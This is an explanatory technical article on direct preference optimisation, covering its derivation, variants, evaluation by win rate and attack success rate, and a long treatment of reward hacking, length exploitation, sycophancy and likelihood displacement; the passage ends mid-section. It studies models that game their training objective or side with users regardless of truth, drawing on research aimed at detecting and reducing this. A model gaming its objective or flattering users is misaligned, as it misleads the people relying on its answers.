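# The robustness of direct preference optimisation: distribution shift, adversarial prompts and reward hacking

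## How preference optimisation works, offline and online

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on judgements about which of two answers is better. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues proposed it in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure developers then used to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions and declines dangerous requests. DPO needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training, so it takes little compute and is fairly stable. However, everything the model learns about good and bad answers comes from a dataset collected beforehand. Real users send prompts unlike those in the dataset, some try to defeat the model's refusals, and the training loss can keep falling after the answers have stopped improving.

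Before preference training, developers pretrain the model to predict text and then train it to imitate example answers, a stage known as supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They usually start preference training from the SFT model and keep a frozen copy of it as the reference model, written π_ref, to measure how far the trained model departs from that starting point.

### From comparisons to a reward

Preference optimisation trains a model on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x, a preferred answer w and a rejected answer l. A human annotator, or now more often another language model, reads both answers and picks one. People find this easier than writing a good answer, which is much of the appeal of preference data.

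Turning choices into something a computer can optimise takes a theory of how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of 1950s statistics for paired comparisons. It supposes that each answer y to a prompt x has a hidden score, its reward r(x, y), and that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(w beats l) = σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

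If two answers have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. Adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves these probabilities unchanged. The model also assumes that preferences fit consistently on a single scale, which real preferences do not always do. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, point to cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and to annotators who want different things.

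RLHF first fits a reward model to the pairs, choosing the scores that make the observed choices most likely. It then trains the language model, π, to maximise

average reward − β × KL( π ‖ π_ref )

The second term is the KL divergence from the reference model. It is the average, over answers sampled from π, of the logarithm of π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x), the ratio of an answer's probability under the two models. It is zero when the models agree and grows as π puts more probability on answers that the reference model would rarely produce. The coefficient β scales this penalty, so a larger β keeps π closer to the reference model. The penalty keeps π near the kind of answers the reward model was trained on, because the reward model is reliable only there. It also preserves variety, because without it the best strategy is to give all probability to the single answer with the highest score.

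### The DPO loss

This objective looks as though it calls for reinforcement learning, since the answers in the average come from the model under training. But it has an exact solution on paper. Lambert, in *Lecture 6*, of his course on RLHF, works through the algebra line by line. Dividing the objective by −β turns the maximisation into a minimisation, over answers drawn from π, of the average of

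log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) − r(x, y) / β

The reward term can move inside the logarithm, which leaves π divided by π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ). That denominator is the reference model with each answer's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Its values do not add up to 1, so divide them by their sum over all possible answers, Z(x). The expression is now the KL divergence between π and the rescaled reference model, minus log Z(x), and log Z(x) does not depend on π at all. A KL divergence is smallest, at zero, when its two distributions coincide. Hence the optimal model is

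π_opt(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

With β = 0.1, an answer whose reward exceeds another's by 0.1 gains on it by a factor of e, about 2.7.

Nobody can use this formula directly, because Z(x) is a sum over every text the model could write. Rafailov and colleagues turned it around instead, solving for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π_opt(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Both contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels. What remains is a preference probability that contains nothing but the two language models, and training can maximise the likelihood of the observed choices by adjusting π itself. The DPO loss for one pair is

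loss = −log σ( β log( π(w|x) / π_ref(w|x) ) − β log( π(l|x) / π_ref(l|x) ) )

and training minimises its average over the dataset. The quantity β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) is the implicit reward of an answer. The implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one is the margin, so the loss is −log σ(margin).

Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the preferred answer w a probability of 0.02 and the rejected answer 0.04. After some training, the probabilities are 0.03 and 0.01. The first has risen by a factor of 1.5 and the second has fallen to a quarter of its original value, so the ratio between them has grown by a factor of 6. The margin is 0.1 × ln 6 = 0.179, and the loss is 0.608, down from ln 2 = 0.693 at the start, when π and π_ref were identical. The model now implies only a 54% chance that the annotator prefers w, up from 50%. To imply 90%, it would have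 to increase the ratio from its starting value by a factor of 9^10, about 3.5 billion. A change that large is plausible for a long answer, because its probability is a product over hundreds of tokens and small changes at each one multiply. The loss depends only on the ratio, not on whether the preferred answer itself became more likely.

The gradient of the loss pushes the log-probability of w up and that of l down, weighted by β × σ(−margin). Pairs that the model still ranks wrongly therefore get the most weight, while pairs it ranks correctly by a wide margin get very little. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

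They also proved that the change of variables loses no generality, because an implicit reward can express any set of preferences that some reward can express under Bradley-Terry. However, the equivalence with RLHF holds at the optimum, which a training run may never reach. RLHF explicitly applies the KL penalty to answers the model has just written. In DPO the penalty is only implicit in the form of the loss, and, as Raheja and Pochhi stress, it does not constrain the model on the way to the optimum. This is one cause of over-optimisation, in which further training improves the objective while true quality falls.

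### Four relatives

Researchers have altered the loss in many ways, and four variants come up often.

Identity preference optimisation (IPO) replaces DPO's log-sigmoid with a squared error. When all annotators agree on a pair, the model can always reduce DPO's loss by widening the margin further. IPO instead sets a target of 1/(2β) for the difference between the two log-ratios and penalises overshooting it. At β = 0.1 the target is 5, and the difference for the pair in the example above is 1.79.

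Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO) uses single answers labelled "good" or "bad" instead of pairs. It treats the two labels asymmetrically, based on the finding in behavioural economics that people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain.

Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) combines preference training with SFT. Its loss is the ordinary imitation loss plus a term that favours higher odds, p/(1 − p), for the preferred answer than for the rejected one. ORPO computes these odds using only the model being trained, so it needs no reference model.

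Simple preference optimisation (SimPO) also drops the reference model. It uses the average log-probability per token as the implicit reward, which counters the bias towards long answers. Its loss includes a target margin γ by which the preferred answer's reward should exceed the rejected answer's.

Lambert thinks the choice among such losses matters far less than the base model and the data.

### Training on fresh answers

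DPO and these four related methods are usually offline, meaning that the comparisons they use exist before training starts. Online methods sample new answers during training and have them judged.

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is the algorithm used in the classic RLHF pipeline. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the KL penalty is subtracted from the score. PPO then raises the probability of answers that scored better than expected and lowers the probability of the rest, with a limit on how far one update can go. A second network, the value function, learns to predict the expected score. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces that network's prediction with the mean reward of several answers to the same prompt. If two of eight attempts at a maths problem are right and earn a reward of 1, the mean is 0.25, so the right attempts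 count as +0.75 and the wrong ones as −0.25. The original version also divides these values by the group's standard deviation. The reward can come from a learned model, but for mathematics and code a program can often check the answer, which is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

In *Large Language Model Post-Training*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) use "offline" and "online" to describe whether data collection continues during training, and "on-policy" and "off-policy" to describe where the answers come from. On-policy answers come from the model being trained, or from a recent copy of it, and all others are off-policy. A dataset that developers sample from the SFT model just before running DPO is thus offline but, at the first update, on-policy. It becomes less on-policy as training changes the model. A public dataset of other models' answers is off-policy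 from the start, and for that case Rafailov and colleagues advised first fine-tuning the reference model on the preferred answers, to narrow the mismatch between that model and the data.

Iterative and online DPO fall between DPO on a fixed dataset and PPO. In iterative DPO, the current model answers a set of prompts, a judge labels pairs of its answers, and DPO trains the model on those pairs. The improved model then writes the answers for the next round. In online DPO, each round is a single batch. *Ministral 3* (2026), the report on Mistral's small open models, describes one version. For each prompt, the model writes two answers and a reward model estimates the probability that the first is better. The loss includes both possible orderings, each weighted by its probability, so that a near-tie does not count as a clear win. Any answer that falls into an endless loop loses automatically.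 A fixed dataset would contain few examples of such loops unless the model that wrote it had the same fault.

Online DPO keeps DPO's simple loss but needs more resources than offline DPO, because a judge must be available throughout training and generating answers takes machine time. Reasoning models need even more machine time because they write at length before they answer. For the reinforcement learning of a 32-billion-parameter model, *Olmo 3* (2025) used 20 machines to generate text and 8 to train on it.

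### Win rates and attack success rates

Researchers usually measure general quality by win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the model's answer to one from a fixed baseline. Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and PPO on summarising Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge and human-written summaries as the baseline. DPO's win rate was about 61% and PPO's about 57%, both at a sampling temperature of 0. Temperature controls how random the output is, and PPO did best at 0.

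Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4 as a cheap judge of summaries and checked its verdicts against people's. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's best 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred them 47% of the time when its prompt asked simply for the better summary, and 54% when the prompt also asked for concision, so the wording of the prompt decided which method won. With the simple prompt, GPT-4 favoured longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. It agreed with humans on 67% to 70% of individual judgements, about as often as humans agreed with each other (65%), so it is a fair substitute for one more human rater but no better. Later benchmarks such as AlpacaEval 2 correct statistically for length. But if a language model also labels the training pairs and shares a preference with the judge, training on those labels will raise the score from the judge whether or not people would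 notice an improvement.

Resistance to misuse is measured by the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a harmful answer. Here too a judge, usually a language model or a trained classifier, decides what counts as harmful. Counting every reply without a refusal phrase as harmful gives a different rate from counting only replies that would actually help an attacker. The number of attempts matters at least as much. A prompt that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent tries. A fixed list of prompts measures resistance to known attacks only, so an adaptive attack, developed against the defended model itself, is a harder test. A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero, so the rate means little without a measure of over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

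### DPO in the pipelines of 2025 and 2026

Developers' own reports show that open models regularly use DPO, mostly as one stage of several. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes the sequence SFT, then DPO, then RLVR. The institute kept this sequence for Olmo 3 but changed the purpose of the DPO stage. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, the developers took 200,000 prompts and used a strong model (Qwen3 32B) to generate every preferred answer and a weak one (Qwen3 0.6B) to generate every rejected answer, with no judge comparing the two. Further training a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model to imitate the strong model's answers lowered its average benchmark score from 70.3 to 64.5, whereas DPO on the same answers paired with the weak ones raised it to 72.9. In a separate comparison, from a single run, SFT alone scored 70.1, SFT with DPO 72.7,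 SFT with RLVR 71.9, and all three stages together 74.1.

Roughly 6% of those 200,000 prompts come from safety datasets, and on them, too, "preferred" means "written by the larger model". Scores by stage suggest that general appeal and safety need not move together:

| Model in *Olmo 3* | Measure | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, reasoning | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 43.9 | 50.6 | 52.1 |
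| 7B, reasoning | Safety score | 65.8 | 67.7 | 70.7 |
| 7B, instruct | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 21.8 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| 7B, instruct | Safety score | 89.5 | 89.9 | 87.6 |
| 32B, instruct | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | 42.2 | 69.7 | 59.8 |
| 32B, instruct | Safety score | 92.1 | 88.9 | 89.5 |

DPO raised the 32B instruct model's win rate by 27.5 points and lowered its safety score by 3.2 points. The 7B models show no such loss at that stage, so DPO can reduce safety but does not always do so. Benchmarks can also miss a change. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that the rate at which Olmo 3 7B goes along with users' assertions more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed elevated through RLVR. Training only on the strong-against-weak pairs raised this rate more than training only on pairs that GPT-4.1 had judged.

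Newer reports tend to favour online DPO. *Ministral 3* reports that it clearly beat both SFT and offline variants, but gives no figures. Mistral's developers also ran online DPO after GRPO on their reasoning models to repair conversational quality. This improved the 14B and 8B models' results on public chat benchmarks, but not noticeably the 3B model's. *Apertus 1.5* (October 2026) is more mixed. Its developers trained the 8B model with online DPO alone, but the same recipe gave the 70B model short and brittle answers, so they added an offline DPO stage first. Preference training as a whole raised the average benchmark score from 49.3% to 54.8% for the 8B model and from 55.3% to 61.2% for the 70B model, while safety improved by 3.9 and 5.4 points respectively.

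β values can't be compared across papers without checking whether each loss sums or averages log-probabilities over the tokens of an answer. *Apertus 1.5* used β = 25 offline and β = 0.1 online. Its offline loss averages the log-probabilities, whereas standard DPO sums them. For a 250-token answer, β = 25 on the average is equivalent to β = 0.1 on the sum.

Some developers still optimise preferences offline, and others do not use preferences at all. *EngGPT2* (2026) follows SFT with Anchored Preference Optimization, an off-policy variant of DPO. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a final stage that uses a form of GRPO on verifiable rewards. The stated reason is that a program can check every training prompt and a learned reward model would only add noise. This approach does not work for teaching a model tact or when to refuse, because a program cannot check those behaviours in the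 same way.

Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, observes that DPO is seldom mentioned in discussions of the most capable models. He suspects that large laboratories have the engineers to run methods that can achieve better results, and calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". This is a hypothesis based on his experience, and he gives no controlled comparison at that scale.

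## Reward hacking when there is no separate reward model

Reward hacking means scoring well on the training objective without doing what its designers intended. In RLHF, reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to give answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but a model may still be able to hack DPO's training objective.

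However, a DPO model defines an implicit reward for every text it could write, although the preference data covers only a tiny fraction of those texts. The trained model is, by construction, the optimal policy for this reward. If the reward is too high for an answer that no annotator saw, the model therefore already gives that answer too much probability. In RLHF, by contrast, the policy learns to exploit the reward model's errors only by sampling answers that the reward model scores too highly.

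In DPO, reward hacking means that the loss falls as the margins on the dataset's preference pairs widen, but the model's answers get no better or get worse.

### Overfitting, over-optimisation and exploited cues

This is easy to confuse with ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorises its training pairs. A held-out set reveals overfitting, because the loss rises on the held-out pairs while it keeps falling on the training pairs.

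A held-out set of comparisons may not reveal over-optimisation, which shows in the answers the model writes. The set tests whether the model can rank two existing answers, usually written by another model or by a person, and contains none of the answers that the model came to favour during training. Over-optimisation can also begin before the model has seen any pair twice, when it has had little chance to memorise the data.

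An exploited cue is a feature that correlates with preference but is not what people value. The standard example is length: good answers are often slightly longer than bad ones, so a model can lower its loss by favouring longer answers. This does little harm while quality rises with length, but it becomes over-optimisation when the model writes answers so long that quality no longer rises with length. Over-optimisation can also occur without an exploited cue, because of chance errors in a small dataset.

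### Quality against distance from the reference model

The usual way of measuring over-optimisation comes from RLHF. Human judgements are expensive, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. Smaller "proxy" reward models learned from the labels, a language model optimised its answers against a proxy, and the gold model kept the true score. That score rose and then fell as the language model moved away from its starting point. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial model, the curve for reinforcement learning was

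gold score = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are fitted constants. The score peaks where log d = a/b − 1. For best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one the proxy likes best, the curve was d (a − b d). Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores. A KL penalty in the reward did not: the gold score depended only on the divergence the model had reached, so the penalty acted like stopping early. Gao and colleagues warned that this last result might be sensitive to their training settings.

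*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) looked for the same curve without a separate reward model. It compares DPO, IPO and sequence likelihood calibration (SLiC). The SLiC loss, max(0, 1 − margin), drops to zero once the margin reaches 1. The researchers trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on 92,000 pairs of Reddit summaries, using seven values of β for each loss and size. Training was a single pass through the data, and after each quarter of it, GPT-4 compared the model's summaries of 256 held-out posts with those in the dataset.

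With all three losses, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. Runs with a small β, which lets the model move far from the reference, often did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as the divergence kept growing. The 1B model over-optimised almost at once. The 6.9B model was more resistant, and with IPO it showed little or no decline. IPO also ended with lower divergence than the other two losses, as its fixed target would suggest.

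Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results well with win rate in place of the gold score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d, the shape Gao found for best-of-n, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate but do not establish the exact formula. The researchers ran each configuration once and reported no error bars, and a win rate measured on 256 prompts has a standard error of about 3 points, so the position of any single peak is uncertain. The finding is credible because the hump recurred across losses and model sizes. It also appeared when DPO and SLiC were used to train a different model, Gemma 2 2B, on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless (HH) dialogue data.

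Neither the loss nor the implicit reward's ranking accuracy (the share of pairs it ranked correctly) predicted the win rate. With IPO, ranking accuracy and win rate were weakly linked, but only because larger models did better on both. The link disappeared among models of the same size.

These experiments used older, smaller models, but later work finds the same pattern. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) repeats the measurement over two passes through the Reddit and Anthropic data, judged by a gold reward model, and reports that earlier remedies do not prevent the decline. In *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) trained models of 7 to 34 billion parameters on UltraFeedback, a public set of answers from many language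 models. DPO's win rate rose over the first few passes and then dropped markedly for every base model tested. Their models saw each pair several times, so ordinary overfitting may explain part of that drop, but it is less likely to explain a decline that starts a quarter of the way through the first pass.

### Answers the loss does not constrain

One explanation, also from the scaling study, is that DPO's loss contains only ratios between the two answers in a pair, so it does not limit the probability of answers outside the dataset. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, all equally likely under the reference model. One annotator prefers the first to the second, another prefers the second to the first, and nobody judges the third. The loss is lowest when the first two are equally probable, but it does not depend on how probable they are. A model that gives them 50% each has the same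 loss as one that gives them 1% each and the third 98%. A KL penalty on sampled answers would be large for the second model because it is far from the reference.

Real datasets leave far more room than this, because the number of possible texts grows exponentially with their length and the number of comparisons does not. Rafailov and colleagues proved that, when the data include conflicts like the one above, infinitely many models minimise the loss while giving probability to answers outside the data. They also trained a small recurrent network on a toy task in which each answer was a short sequence of choices among three actions. After imitating three sequences and training on a single preference pair, the network put a substantial share of its probability on sequences that were not in the data. This happened with all three losses and at β values from 0.01 to 0.5. Repeated DPO runs spread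 the probability differently, as expected if many solutions are equally good. Some of the probability on these unseen sequences came from the preferred sequence, an effect called likelihood displacement.

A second, more speculative explanation works at the level of individual tokens. On this account, the value of a half-written answer is a kind of soft maximum over every possible next token, including tokens that never follow that text in the data. As β shrinks, the soft maximum approaches a true maximum, so a single overestimated token can inflate the value more. This would explain why runs with small β deteriorate sooner.

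### Length

Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, measured how DPO amplifies a small bias towards longer answers. In Anthropic's HH data, preferred answers average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, a difference of about 5%. In the Reddit summaries, the averages are 37.9 and 35.2, a difference of about 8%. Yet a 2.8B Pythia model trained with DPO wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data, and its answers grew longer as β decreased.

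The researchers then scored two sets of answers with the implicit reward. Length had little or no correlation with the reward on the dataset's own answers, but accounted for 30% to 46% of its variation on answers the trained model had written. Checking the implicit reward only on the dataset would therefore have revealed little of this dependence on length. The scaling study repeated the test at other model sizes and found that the 1B model relied on length far more than the larger ones did. The study suggests that a model with limited capacity learns the simplest available feature.

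One remedy is to subtract α|y| from the reward in the original RLHF objective, where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and α sets the price of each. The derivation of DPO then goes through as before and ends in

loss = −log σ( margin + α|w| − α|l| )

The added terms attribute part of the preference to length. Suppose α = 0.01 and the preferred answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one. At the start of training the margin is zero, and the loss is 0.313 instead of 0.693, because the length difference already explains some of the annotator's choice. The weight on the pair's gradient falls from 0.5 to 0.27 (times β). If the preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter, the weight rises to 0.73. The model therefore learns most from pairs in which the annotator preferred the answer despite its being shorter.

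With this penalty, models trained at low β wrote answers as short as those of ordinary DPO at β = 0.5, and their win rates were nearly 20% higher on the HH data and 15% higher on the summaries. At equal β, the penalty made no statistically significant difference to the win rate. This is still encouraging because GPT-4, the judge, is biased towards long answers.

The alternative is to normalise for length, because DPO's implicit reward adds up a contribution from every token. If each token of an answer becomes 2% more probable than under the reference model, 50 tokens add about 1 to the log-ratio and 200 tokens add about 4, so small changes repeated over a long answer can widen the margin. SimPO removes this advantage for long answers by averaging its reward over tokens. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) gives a theoretical argument that DPO's optimisation is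 sensitive to length, and proposes a reweighted likelihood that shortened outputs by 10% to 40% while improving performance.

The two approaches did not do equally well in a comparison by Rashidinejad and Tian (2024), in *Sail into the Headwind*. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length:

| Starting model and preference pairs | DPO | DPO with length penalty | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
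| Llama 3 8B after SFT, existing HelpSteer2 pairs | 18.5 | 11.0 | 25.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, its own answers to HelpSteer2 prompts | 40.9 | 33.7 | 43.2 |
| Llama 3 8B after SFT, existing UltraFeedback pairs | 22.5 | 18.7 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, its own answers to UltraFeedback prompts | 44.2 | 44.1 | 43.2 |

SimPO beat DPO in three of the four settings, while the penalty never beat DPO. The researchers used SimPO and the penalty as baselines for their own method, so they had no special reason to tune either perfectly. Still, the penalty's success on small Pythia models clearly does not carry over to every setup.

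Controlling length does not cure over-optimisation either. In the scaling study, the performance of a 2.8B model with the length penalty still rose and then fell as the model moved away from the reference model, and it did worse than standard DPO when both stayed close to the reference. A length penalty does not address other cues, which are harder to measure.

### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user whether or not the user is right, is harder to measure. Models may learn it because people prefer flattering answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examines this in three public preference datasets, using a grader that considers whether the user's claim is valid. Preferred answers are somewhat more validating on average, but ties are common, and the largest differences often occur where agreeing is appropriate. The pressure to agree varies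 with the topic, the user and the way annotators worked.

Even a dataset with no such difference can make a model more sycophantic. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* reports that this happened to Olmo 3 7B at its DPO stage, although only 5.93% of the preferred answers in the training pairs express agreement, against 6.41% of the rejected ones. The examples of agreement were mostly harmless, such as accepting a correction after missing a fact. The study concludes that the signal is spread thinly over many pairs. Filtering out flattering answers would not have helped, because there were hardly any to remove. This goes further than the length result, where the average difference in the data at least matched the behaviour the model learned.

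*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that, for a fixed reward, optimisation increases sycophancy if sycophantic answers are over-represented among the starting model's high-reward answers. The theorems concern a learned reward model, but RLHF and DPO have the same ideal solution, so the condition should carry over to DPO's implicit reward. The condition concerns answers the model itself would write, which is a reason to check both those answers and the dataset for sycophancy.

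Whether to call this reward hacking depends on what the annotators wanted. If they wanted agreement, the model learned its objective correctly and the fault lies in the data. In the Olmo case, the preference pairs do not favour agreement, so the model learned a behaviour that nobody asked for.

### Poor answers that look good and good answers that look poor

Sparse data can mislead a model even if annotators have no bias and the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Rashidinejad and Tian distinguish two ways this happens. In Type I reward hacking, a poor answer wins a comparison by chance and training makes it more likely. In Type II, a good answer loses by chance and training makes it less likely. Neither is rare, because an answer whose true reward is 1 lower than another's still wins 27% of the time. Among 1,000 poor answers that each appear in a single such comparison, about 270 will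 be labelled "preferred".

Consider one prompt with three answers. A is good and beats B in 99 comparisons out of 99. C is bad, but it beats A in the only comparison that includes it. Write u for the amount by which training has changed the log-odds of A over B, compared with the reference model, and v for the change in the log-odds of C over A. The total DPO loss is

−99 log σ(βu) − log σ(βv)

Training can change u and v independently, and each term keeps falling as its variable grows, so the loss approaches its lower bound of zero only as both go to infinity. The odds of C over A, which are the reference odds times e^v, then also go to infinity, and in the limit the model always answers C. The 99 wins for A make no difference because they are all over B and provide no information about C. Any positive β gives the same limit. A reward model fitted to these comparisons without any other constraint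 would make the same mistake, so the problem is trusting a single comparison completely.

IPO does have a finite optimum. Its loss for the same data, with τ in the role of β, is

99 (u − 1/(2τ))² + (v − 1/(2τ))²

which is zero when u and v both equal 1/(2τ). At τ = 0.1 the target is 5, so training multiplies the odds of C over A by e^5, or about 148. Suppose the reference model gives A a probability of 50%, B 49% and C 1%. The odds of C over A start at 0.02 and end at about 3. The model now answers C three times out of four.

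A larger τ would limit the damage. At τ = 0.5 the multiplier is only 2.7, and C stays rare. But the same cap then applies to A over B, for which the evidence is overwhelming, because τ is a single coefficient and cannot be set separately for the 99 comparisons and the one. SimPO's target margin γ does not help either, because its loss, like DPO's, keeps falling as the gap widens.

The same arithmetic can produce Type II reward hacking. Suppose the reference model is 10 times as likely to produce an excellent answer C as A, but C loses to A in its only comparison. IPO at τ = 0.1 divides the odds of C over A by 148, to 0.07, and DPO drives them to zero. One unlucky label could thus make a model stop handling a rare kind of dangerous request correctly.

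Rashidinejad and Tian proved that these methods can fail even when the odds stay finite, as they do in any real network. They restricted the model so that no answer could be more than e times (about 2.7 times) as probable as another, and let true rewards range from 0 to 1. They then constructed a three-answer problem in which the data cover the best answer well, but DPO, IPO and SimPO all fall short of the best available policy by more than 0.15, with a probability of at least 10%. This result holds for every β and any number of comparisons from two upwards. In a second problem, the initial model is already the best available, but DPO and SimPO make it worse by more than 0.1, again with a probability of at least 10%. IPO does too for τ up to 1. Both problems are deliberate worst cases, so they prove that the failure can happen but not that it is common.

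Their results also show that staying near the reference model is not a sufficient safeguard. The reference model may not reflect which answers the dataset covers well, particularly if other models wrote those answers. Preventing Type I does not necessarily prevent Type II. A rule that follows only well-covered answers would avoid the lucky C, but it would also abandon a good answer that the initial model was already likely to give but that is rare in the data. The researchers' repair, POWER-DL, therefore has a separate mechanism for each type.

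### Whether early stopping is enough

If quality rises before it falls, a developer could stop training at the peak. The example of A, B and C supports this. Suppose training adjusts a separate score for each answer. At first every comparison has the same effect, so A gains from 99 of them and loses from one, and C falls further behind A. Only when the model ranks A far above B do those 99 comparisons lose most of their effect, so that the single win for C outweighs them. In between, there is a long period in which the model has learned to prefer A to B but not yet C to A.

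Most preference data do not offer that protection. The standard version of UltraFeedback has one pair per prompt, so only what the model generalises from other prompts can counteract a misleading label. The model will also learn different errors at different times, but each training run has only one stopping point.

It is also hard to know when to stop training. A common rule of thumb is to train for a single pass, but that would have been too long for many runs in the scaling study. Neither the loss nor the ranking accuracy tracked quality in that study, and Barla and colleagues found that the checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out pairs did not have the best win rate. Developers can instead generate answers at each checkpoint and have them judged, as the scaling study did. This works, but it gives up some of DPO's simplicity, and it selects the checkpoint the judge rates highest, which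 may not be the best one. Average win rates can also hide a decline in a narrow area, such as the fall in safety of the Olmo 3 32B instruct model at its DPO stage.

Park and colleagues provide the best evidence that a DPO model can be disappointing even at its peak win rate. They followed two runs over two passes through the HH data. Standard DPO reached its highest win rate within the first 10% of the first pass, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. After that, only length and divergence increased. The run with a length penalty improved steadily to the end and finished with a higher win rate, answers almost half as long and less than 40% of the divergence. Stopping the standard run at its peak would have preserved a model that had mostly learned to write longer answers. Park and colleagues suspect that writing longer answers was an easy way to appeal to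 the judge and kept the model from learning subtler features of good answers.

Early stopping is therefore worth doing, provided that someone judges actual outputs, because it takes little effort and guards against the worst declines. But it only selects a point on the curve that the data and the loss have produced, much as the KL penalty did in Gao and colleagues' experiments. In Park's experiment, a different loss gave a better curve.

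## Why preferred answers can lose probability during training

The DPO loss can fall while both answers become less likely, because it depends only on the ratio between their probabilities. In the earlier example, training raised the preferred answer's probability from 0.02 to 0.03 and lowered the rejected answer's from 0.04 to 0.01, for a loss of 0.608. Probabilities of 0.01 and 0.0033 give the same loss, but both are lower than under the reference model. In that case, the two answers' combined probability falls from 6% to 1.3%, and the other 4.7 percentage points go to answers that nobody judged.

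Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred answers during training even though the loss has also fallen. They call it benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if those answers are much worse, for instance because they mean the opposite.

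Displacement is common, and *DPO-Shift* (2025) finds it on test data as well as on the training pairs. It also tends to continue once it has begun. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026), Pipano, Sabach and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B Instruct with DPO for four passes over a set of Reddit summaries. Of the preferred answers that lost probability in the first pass, 99.6% continued to lose probability in each of the next three.

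### One prompt and one word

Researchers had attributed displacement to limited model capacity, interference between many training examples, or the SFT stage. Razin and colleagues showed that none of these is necessary. In their experiment, each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say in one word whether it agreed. After one pass of SFT, they ran DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, with one preferred word and one rejected word. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred word's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

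| Model | Preferred word, rejected word | Probability of preferred word | Gains with the same meaning | Gains with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | No, Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | No (with a leading space) | Yes |
| Gemma 2B | No, Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | no | yes, Yeah |
| Llama 3 8B | Sure, Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure | Maybe, No, Never |
| Llama 3 8B | Yes, No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes | none notable |

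Training a model to prefer "No" to "Never" made "Yes" more likely. When the preferred and rejected words were opposites, the preferred word could lose even more probability, but the damage was slight because other spellings of the same word gained it. Results were similar with IPO and with models that had skipped SFT.

### How similarity causes the fall

A language model turns the text so far into a list of numbers, the hidden vector h. It also has an output vector W_z for every token z in its vocabulary. The score of a token is the inner product W_z · h, and the softmax function converts scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. That sum is the same for both answers when each is a single token, so it cancels in the log-ratio:

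log π(w|x) − log π(l|x) = (W_w − W_l) · h

To widen the margin, gradient descent therefore moves h in the direction W_w − W_l. A step of size s in that direction changes the score of any token z by

s × W_z · (W_w − W_l)

For the preferred token this equals s × ( |W_w|² − W_w · W_l ), which shrinks as the two output vectors become more alike, because whatever they have in common cancels in the difference W_w − W_l. The tokens that gain most are those whose output vectors align most strongly with this difference, and they need not resemble the preferred answer.

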